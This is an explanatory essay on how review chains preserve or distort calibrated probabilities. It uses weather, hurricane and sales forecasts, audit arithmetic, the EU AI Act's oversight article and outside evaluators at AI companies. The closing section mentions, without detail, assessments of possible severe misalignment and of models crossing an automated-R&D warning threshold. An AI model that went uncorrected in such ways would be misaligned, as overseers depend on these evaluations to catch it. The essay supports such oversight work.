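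The broadcaster's same-day rain forecasts were well calibrated from 40% to 90%, but its low forecasts were much too high. When the broadcaster gave a 20% chance of rain, it rained only 5.5% of the time. From April to September, same-day forecasts averaged 26%, but it rained in just under 18% of cases.

Bickel and Kim suggest that part of this bias came from the editing software. Forecasters changed the probability indirectly, by editing the description, for instance from "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder". An algorithm then made the smallest change to the underlying weather variables that would fit the new words. Any probability up to 29% counted as dry, so the software seems to have treated all such values as nearly the same. A reviewer who edits only the words can therefore make the attached probability less accurate.

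Bickel and Kim also credit the forecasters with adding considerable skill, which they measure as the percentage improvement in the Brier score over always stating the base rate. Skill was 36% for same-day forecasts and 5% at six days, but −12% at eight days, where the forecasts came from the computer alone. Weather further ahead is harder to predict, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of human editing. The computer's data may also have been worse. A rival company, CustomWeather, had a similar drop in skill after six days, and its founder blamed low-resolution data without usable rain probabilities.

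Bickel, Floehr and Kim's *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers* compares both companies with the National Weather Service, the US government forecaster, using almost 13 million forecasts from November 2008 to October 2010. The Weather Channel's average bias towards rain had become much smaller. Its next-day forecasts from April to September gave an average 22.5% chance of rain, and it rained 21.8% of the time.

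The National Weather Service, by contrast, underestimated the chance of rain. In the same months, its forecasts for one to three days ahead averaged 17.4%, but it rained 21.9% of the time. Some of this gap arose because the service often showed no probability when the chance of rain was below 20%, and the researchers counted these blanks as zero, as they thought most readers would.

The Weather Channel's forecasts were still less skilful than the government's. In the north-east, where the two forecasts covered the same hours, the government's skill scores were 11% to 25% higher in the cool season. Bickel and colleagues conclude that the company added no skill to the forecasts the public could already get from the government.

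The company deliberately avoided forecasting a 50% chance of rain because it thought users would read that number as "we don't know", and this made its forecasts worse. It rained only about 22% of the time, so a 50% forecast would have meant that rain was much more likely than usual. Eight days ahead, the company gave a 60% chance of rain more often than any other number, including for over 20% of the days that stayed dry. An editor who moves a claim away from 50% to make it sound more useful makes it worse in the same way.

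### AI and official hurricane forecasts

The US National Hurricane Center issues a new forecast of each storm's path and strength every six hours. Its forecasters choose between many computer models, and in 2025 they used AI models in live forecasting for the first time. The best of these came from Google DeepMind. *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (Google DeepMind, 2026) reports that the model's forecasts can give an extra day of warning.

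*Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) compares the official forecasts with the models for the 2025 season. In the Atlantic, the official storm-track forecasts were more accurate than those of nearly every model, but DeepMind's were slightly better from 12 to 72 hours ahead. In the eastern Pacific, DeepMind's model did especially well from 48 to 120 hours ahead.

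The gap grew in 2026. The hurricane specialist Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, reports that up to 6 September, DeepMind's track forecasts beat the official ones by as much as 30% at five days. The two were about equal on storm strength. The Atlantic had no hurricane until October (Meszaros, 2026, *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*), so these figures probably reflect Pacific storms more than Atlantic ones.

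The official forecasters start from many models, so this isn't a simple comparison of a forecast before and after human editing. But when DeepMind's forecast was available in time, they could have copied it. Where DeepMind's track forecast was more accurate on average, departing from it made the official one worse.

Some of these departures were deliberate. A model's predicted track can shift back and forth between runs, and people planning an evacuation need a steady forecast. Lowry writes that the Hurricane Center knowingly gives up some accuracy to keep its forecasts steady. As Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in 2026, DeepMind's track was substantially more accurate than the official one but at first jumped around far more.

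Smoothing can hide real evidence as well as noise. Suppose new data justify raising the chance of a landfall from 30% to 70%, but a forecaster states 50% today and plans to state 70% tomorrow. The forecaster knows that today's number is too low. But if the jump to 70% was only a quirk of one model run, the smoother forecast will probably be more accurate. An organisation could check which case is more common by testing whether its past revisions tended to be followed by others in the same direction.

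None of these track figures measure calibration. Track error is the distance between a storm's predicted position and its actual one, and a model could have the smallest average error while producing forecasts that are far too confident. To check calibration, researchers could use the many alternative tracks a model produces for each storm. If 16 of 64 tracks pass over a city, the model in effect gives that city a 25% chance of a hit. If the model is well calibrated, about a quarter of the cities given that chance should be hit.

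Lowry (2026), in *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal*, reports a test that comes closer to this. The company HurriLab used a version of the energy score to compare models' sets of tracks for Hurricane Isaias, which struck Florida in October 2026. DeepMind's models scored best, and the conventional models scored worst by far. But a single storm can't show whether a model's probabilities are calibrated.

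The Hurricane Center gives probabilities that a storm will form, so its calibration on that question can be tested. In 2025, its two-day probabilities were generally well calibrated in the Atlantic, according to Cangialosi and colleagues. Storms formed more often than some of its lower seven-day probabilities indicated. The forecasters can therefore be well calibrated on one question even though an AI model is more accurate on another.

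### Information that the model lacks

People are most likely to improve a forecast when they have information missing from the computer's data. The sales software used little except past sales, so a planner who knew about a coming promotion could add useful information. In the 2006 paper, Fildes and colleagues review experiments in which adjustments for such events usually improved accuracy, provided the information was reliable and random variation didn't hide the effect.

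The same review reports that people adjust forecasts even when they have no new information, partly because they see patterns in random movements, and that this makes the forecasts less accurate. In one experiment, participants kept making changes even though a display showed that the changes were making the forecasts worse and costing them money.

The four-company data fit this explanation but don't prove it. The researchers couldn't see how good the staff's information was, so they inferred it from the size of each adjustment. Good information can also lead to a bad forecast. Staff who know about a promotion may correctly expect sales to rise but overestimate the increase, especially if colleagues in marketing are enthusiastic.

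Knowing a model's weaknesses can also help. In 2025, the European weather centre's AI model predicted hurricane tracks well but greatly underestimated their strength. Lowry reports that it did worse on strength than a simple forecast based on past storms. In August 2026, the centre introduced a correction that cut the error by a factor of three when applied to the 2025 storms. A forecaster who knew about the problem could have trusted the model's track and ignored its wind speeds.

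Human forecasters also kept an advantage on some difficult cases. Cangialosi and colleagues found that the official forecasts predicted the very rapid strengthening of several 2025 storms better than the models did, but they don't say what information made the difference.

Companies could learn which kinds of information improve forecasts by recording the reason for every change to a forecast. In a survey of 149 forecasters, mostly in the United States, 69% said their companies did this. Fildes and Goodwin found that none of the four companies they observed did it effectively, so their staff couldn't compare changes based on a confirmed order with changes based on a hunch.

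## Which review designs preserve honest uncertainty?

Researchers could measure how sales planners changed software forecasts because the companies had kept the original numbers. Most review chains keep only the final document, so nobody can later tell who added or removed doubt. Some designs keep better records, while others stop doubt from disappearing. Together, these designs cover every step from the AI's answer to sign-off, but researchers have tested them only at single steps, if at all, and few of the tests measured calibration.

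| Design | Failure it addresses | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the original probability in a fixed field | Rewriting changes the certainty | AI pipelines: hiding the field hurt search answers a lot, maths reviews little |
| Add estimates without overwriting | Nobody can trace an error to a layer | Sales forecasts, where the old numbers survived |
| Ask for the reviewer's estimate first | The reviewer's own evidence vanishes into the AI's number | A card game, with a gain of about two points |
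| Record what evidence each estimate uses | People count the same evidence twice | Mathematics, and mistakes by radiologists |
| Separate the estimate from the decision | The stakes distort the probability | Argument only |
| Preserve dissent | An agreed text hides disagreement | Case studies of Iraq and the IPCC |
| Recalibrate at the end | Consistent over- or underconfidence | Canadian intelligence forecasts |
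| Remove layers that add nothing | Reviewers add error | Fact-checking and sales forecasts |
| Give the final reader access to the source | Caveats drop out on the way | Reading tests on relayed articles |

### A record for each claim

Suppose the company in the supplier example attaches this record to the claim "The supplier will miss the 30 June deadline".

| Entry | Probability | Evidence used |
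|---|---|---|
| AI system | 70% | Supplier's accounts, trade news |
| Analyst, before seeing the AI's entry | 40% | Call with the supplier, trade news |
| Analyst, afterwards | 75% | All of the above |
| Supervisor | 75% | Nothing new |
| Executive | No new estimate; orders the backup part because the chance is above 20% | The record |

Software copies the 70% from version to version, so a model that rewrites the text never handles the number. The agents that Fan and colleagues trained also pass on their probability as a separate item. Telling the rewriting model to preserve the degree of certainty is a weaker safeguard. When Belem and colleagues tried this, the degree of certainty still changed in about two in five sentences.

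The record also has to keep the claim's exact wording. If an editor broadens the claim to "The supplier is unreliable", the 70% no longer applies, and the field should stay blank until someone makes a new estimate. Keeping the number fixed also preserves any error in the original estimate.

In one design, each reviewer adds a line to the record instead of replacing the last one. The nonprofit AI evaluator METR (2026) did something similar after reviewing part of a risk report by the AI company Anthropic. It published both its original review and an updated one, and it recommends the original, which assessed the report as METR first received it. When every entry is kept, readers can quote whichever number is most convenient, so a company using this design needs a rule about which entry is current.

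Recording the analyst's estimate first partly answers the objection that any displayed number will pull people towards it. The analyst may still move too far after seeing the AI's 70%, but the original 40% stays on record. The AI's scores can then also be recalibrated separately for each level of the analyst's confidence, the remedy that Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez tested in their card game. It is less clear whether writing down a first estimate improves the second one. In several of the experiments on AI advice, everyone answered before seeing the advice, so there was no comparison group that skipped the first estimate.

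The drawbacks are that the analyst has to think about each case twice and that people who have committed to a number may defend it. To limit both, a company could ask for the first entry in only a random tenth of cases and hide it from the supervisor until the outcome is known.

The executive can see from the evidence column that the AI system and the analyst both read the trade news and that the supervisor added nothing. Without the column, the executive could mistake the four numbers for four independent opinions. But the column can miss overlap, because people can't list everything they know, and two language models trained on similar text may make the same mistakes even after reading different documents. Once enough outcomes are known, the auditors can check how often two contributors err together, which is a better guide to overlap than a list of sources.

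### The decision, the dissent and the source

In the record, the executive states a decision and the threshold behind it but does not change the 75% estimate. The sales manager, who has a different threshold, can still use that estimate. Nobody has tested whether this makes the probabilities more honest. Some executives will dislike it because a written threshold lets everyone see how large a risk they were willing to take.

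Several analysts who worked on the Iraq estimate decided that their doubts weren't worth a footnote. If every reviewer is asked for a number, they can express doubt without having to make that decision. Suppose five reviewers give 30%, 35%, 40%, 40% and 80%. The average is 45%, which none of them believes. The reviewer at 80% may have heard about a strike or may have misread the claim, so someone has to ask the reason for the number. Anonymous numbers would reduce herding, but nobody would know which reviewer to ask.

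The final reader should be able to open the AI's original answer and its source documents. Few executives will have time to check every claim this way, so the software could highlight the claims whose wording or probability changed most during review. In Ghafouri and Ferrara's relaying experiment, readers of the original article did much better on factual questions than readers of the relayed version. However, someone who understands the source could still misjudge the probability.

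### Repairing the result or shortening the chain

Recalibrating at the end is easy once outcomes are available, and it removed much of the underconfidence in the Canadian forecasts. But Mandel and Barnes warn against fitting rules to small sets of forecasts, and a new AI model or a new supervisor can immediately make an old rule wrong. A sensible check is to fit the rule on older cases and test it on newer ones. Only one layer should apply the rule, to avoid correcting the same bias twice.

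Removing a layer avoids its errors. In the fact-checking experiment, leaving the AI to decide the cases in which it was confident improved accuracy, and measuring forecast value added can identify steps that make forecasts worse. But some layers are useful in ways that an average score misses. In the German screening programme, radiologists found a cancer in about one in 5,800 examinations that the AI had tagged as normal. An audit of 1,000 such examinations would have an 84% chance of containing none of these cancers, so it would probably make the second reading seem unnecessary.

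A layer of review may also make earlier contributors more careful, because they know that someone will check their work. To measure that effect, a company could tell analysts in advance which randomly chosen claims will skip the supervisor, then compare the analysts' own estimates on those claims with their estimates on the rest.

### An audit of one chain

An audit needs claims whose outcomes are known, including the successes, and a logged probability at every stage. It may cover only part of what a review chain produces. Mandel and Barnes, for example, began with 3,881 judgments but kept only the 2,315 that were plain forecasts, leaving out conditional forecasts and explanations of events.

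Someone outside the chain should record the outcomes, preferably without seeing the probabilities. The two experts who did this for the Canadian forecasts agreed on 90% of the 50 forecasts they both checked. If auditors record 5% of outcomes incorrectly, claims correctly given a 90% probability will seem to come true only 86% of the time, and a calibrated chain will look overconfident.

Take the 1,000 claims from the first example again, which the AI system correctly rated at 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2. They now pass through four more stages:

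- A summarising model hardens 100 of the 0.6 claims, so that they go forward at 0.9. Of these, 60 are true.
- An analyst has new evidence about the other 300 claims at 0.6 and correctly splits them into 150 at 0.8 and 150 at 0.4.
- A cautious supervisor moves every probability 0.1 towards 0.5.
- The company recalibrates, replacing each probability with the frequency observed for it.

| After this stage | Average probability | Discrimination | Calibration error | Brier score |
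|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI system | 0.64 | 0.066 | 0 | 0.164 |
| Summary | 0.67 | 0.059 | 0.002 | 0.173 |
| Analyst | 0.67 | 0.071 | 0.002 | 0.161 |
| Supervisor | 0.64 | 0.071 | 0.006 | 0.165 |
| Recalibration | 0.64 | 0.071 | 0 | 0.159 |

The analyst made a real improvement, but the other two layers cancelled it. An auditor who compared only the AI's Brier score (0.164) with the supervisor's (0.165) would miss this and conclude that the review had no effect. Checking only the averages would be even more misleading. The supervisor made almost every group of claims less well calibrated, but the average returned to 0.64, the true base rate, so the auditor would conclude that the supervisor had corrected the summary.

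Recalibration completely undoes the supervisor's damage, but it can't separate the 100 hardened claims from the 400 that warranted 0.9. If the company instead dropped the summary and the supervisor, and the analyst sorted all 400 of the 0.6 claims equally well, the Brier score would be 0.148, which is better than recalibration achieves here.

### How many cases an audit needs

With fewer cases, chance can hide these differences or create them. A standard approximation gives the number of independent cases needed for an 80% chance of detecting a shift, with a 5% risk of a false alarm:

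cases = 7.85 × variance / shift²

For a five-point shift, the last term is 0.05², or 0.0025. The variance depends on the question.

| What the auditors want to know | Variance | Cases needed |
|---|---|---|
| Did a stage move the average probability by five points, if individual changes typically vary by ten? | 0.01 | About 30 |
| Is the AI's mix of ratings above off by five points on average? | 0.164 | About 515 |
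| Are claims rated 0.7 off by five points? | 0.21 | About 660 |
| Does the error for claims rated 0.7 differ by five points between two separate sets, such as before and after a redesign? | 0.42 | About 1,320 in each set |

The first question doesn't involve outcomes, so a company can answer it within weeks. Finding out whether the move was a mistake takes about 20 times as many cases. The Canadian unit produced 1,514 scorable forecasts in almost seven years, so it would have needed about three years to collect 660.

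Comparing Brier scores takes even more cases. Suppose a reviewer raises correct probabilities of 0.7 to 0.75. The two numbers would score equally well if the true frequency were 72.5%, so the auditors have to distinguish 70% from 72.5%, which takes about 2,640 cases. Checking only the claims that a stage changed is often quicker. In the example, the hardened claims have a stated probability of 0.9 but come true 60% of the time, and 20 of them would probably be enough to reveal a gap that large.

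Related claims provide less information than independent ones. If the claims come in groups of ten about the same supplier, and the outcomes within each group have a correlation of 0.2, the auditors need 2.8 times as many claims, or about 1,850 instead of 660. Small samples also inflate the measured calibration error. With only 100 cases, perfectly calibrated ratings of 0.9, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2 would show an average calibration error of 0.0065, which is more than the error the supervisor caused.

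Judgments about rare outcomes are even harder to check, because telling a risk of 1 in 1,000 from one of 2 in 1,000 takes roughly 10,000 cases, which many organisations will never have. They can instead score judgments about more common events that may precede the rare one, such as missed production milestones before a missed delivery. They can also mix in test cases with known answers, or ask half the reviewers for the chance of delay and the other half for the chance of on-time delivery, to see whether the answers add up to 100%. The first two methods assume that people who judge common events or test cases well will also judge rare events well. The third can reveal inconsistency but can't show who is right.

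### Precision, workload and gaming

Rounding answers most of the critics' objection that a numerical probability such as 73% looks more exact than any analyst can be. If calibrated probabilities are spread evenly, rounding them to the nearest ten points raises the Brier score by less than 0.001. The record needs finer steps near 0% and 100%, because if a 3% chance of delay were rounded to zero, the executive would think a delay was impossible.

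The extra work is moderate. If four people each spend one more minute on each of 1,000 claims, they spend about 67 hours in total. The drug company in the sales study spent 80 hours a month on review meetings. Collecting outcomes will probably take longer than collecting estimates. A company could save effort by keeping the full record only for claims close to someone's decision threshold.

People can game scores, but the Brier score gives them no reason to misstate a single estimate. Someone who believes the chance is *p* and states *q* can expect a score of *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)², which is lowest, and therefore best, when *q* equals *p*. This protection fails if only the best scorer gets a prize, because a bold forecaster is then more likely to come first. A manager can also improve the average score by adding easy claims. Auditors can correct for this by comparing each reviewer with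 the previous stage on the same cases. But an analyst who is judged on the improvement between a first and a second estimate could make the first one badly on purpose, so both estimates should count.

### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, which include many used in hiring, credit scoring and policing. A system that forecasts a supplier's deliveries would not normally count as high-risk. The Act as adopted in 2024 set this duty to begin on 2 August 2026 for most high-risk systems and in August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, so a company's deadline depends on its type of system and the outcome of that proposal.

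Under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, providers must design a system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it. The article doesn't require a probability for each output, or require anyone to pass the system's uncertainty on to later readers. The duty to enable correct interpretation may be a good reason to display a confidence score, but it concerns the overseer, not an executive who reads the result two steps later. Other articles require providers to state a system's accuracy in its instructions, but that figure is an average over many cases, so readers can't use it to tell a strong output from a weak one.

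The Act comes closest to prescribing a review chain in its rules for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in camera footage to a database. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for police and border authorities. If both look at the same blurred image, their errors will overlap, and two confirmations may be little more reliable than one. The Act requires the system's logs to identify the people who checked the match, but not to record how sure they were.

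### Outside assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside assessors work inside the companies and publish their own findings. This created another review chain, in which company staff estimate a risk and approve a report, assessors check the evidence, and the company may remove confidential material before the public reads the assessors' conclusions.

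One recent risk report shows why access to the source matters. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic announced in August that AI had sped up its research a good deal, though less than twofold. In the private version of the report, the company put its central estimate just below 2 and considered it more likely too high than too low, though it thought a factor above 2 was plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's main indicators implied 1.97. Like an executive's approval, the public statement shows which side of a threshold the estimate falls on but not how far from it, so it fits a best estimate of 1.3 as well as one of 1.97.

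METR had read the private version of the report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Someone who read only the public report would have had much less reason to suspect this.

Earlier terms gave Anthropic more control over what assessors wrote. For a September summary of tests on the model Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) wrote the first draft, Anthropic could edit it, and METR signed off on the final text. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed another part of the August report for METR, under terms that let Anthropic veto publication or redact anything. Anthropic redacted nothing, and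 METR made minor changes in response to the company's comments but changed no conclusions.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes an arrangement in which a METR team has access similar to an employee's and publishes the results of its risk assessments. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that the company can't veto them, but it can require redactions of certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

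METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it to keep it from other AI developers. METR could share its main conclusions freely and disclose whether its findings depended on redacted material. It also listed the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know where evidence is missing, but they have to trust METR's reading of it. This is an example of what March and Simon call uncertainty absorption, though here METR and Anthropic agreed to it. The public evidence may also be unrepresentative, since companies especially want to hide from competitors what speeds up their research.

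Much of METR's uncertainty reached readers. Its main estimate was that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) also reports the range, from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and the lower estimate of 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models. Brinsa describes the main estimate as the view of most METR staff who worked on the assessment. Readers can tell from this that some staff disagreed, but not how many or what they would have said instead.

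OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, announced in November, covers Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), critics said the programme fell far short of what the company had promised. Under the terms in its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce controls its own report, but OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce may tell readers if these restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the unredacted findings, so the committee and the public may form different impressions of the same risk.

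These published terms protect an assessor's freedom to express doubt, but none requires an assessor to state a probability or pass on a company's own uncertainty. Apollo Research goes furthest in using that freedom. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes the right to explain the conditions and limits of Apollo's work as an essential part of the pilot. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's plan to list the questions it couldn't assess and its statement that OpenAI may not request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable.

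The underlying reports use graded words, which raise the same problems as "likely" and "a fair chance". The headings in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describe unknown severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour generally as "very unlikely". Four supporting arguments reach weaker conclusions, two "unlikely" and two "somewhat unlikely". Several modest arguments can justify a stronger conclusion only if they draw on sufficiently separate evidence, so an assessor could help readers by estimating how much their evidence overlaps.

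Apollo Research can't publish information from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. An engineer's unwritten worry may therefore stay inside the company, like the concerns that never reached NASA's managers. If OpenAI declines to confirm such information, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.
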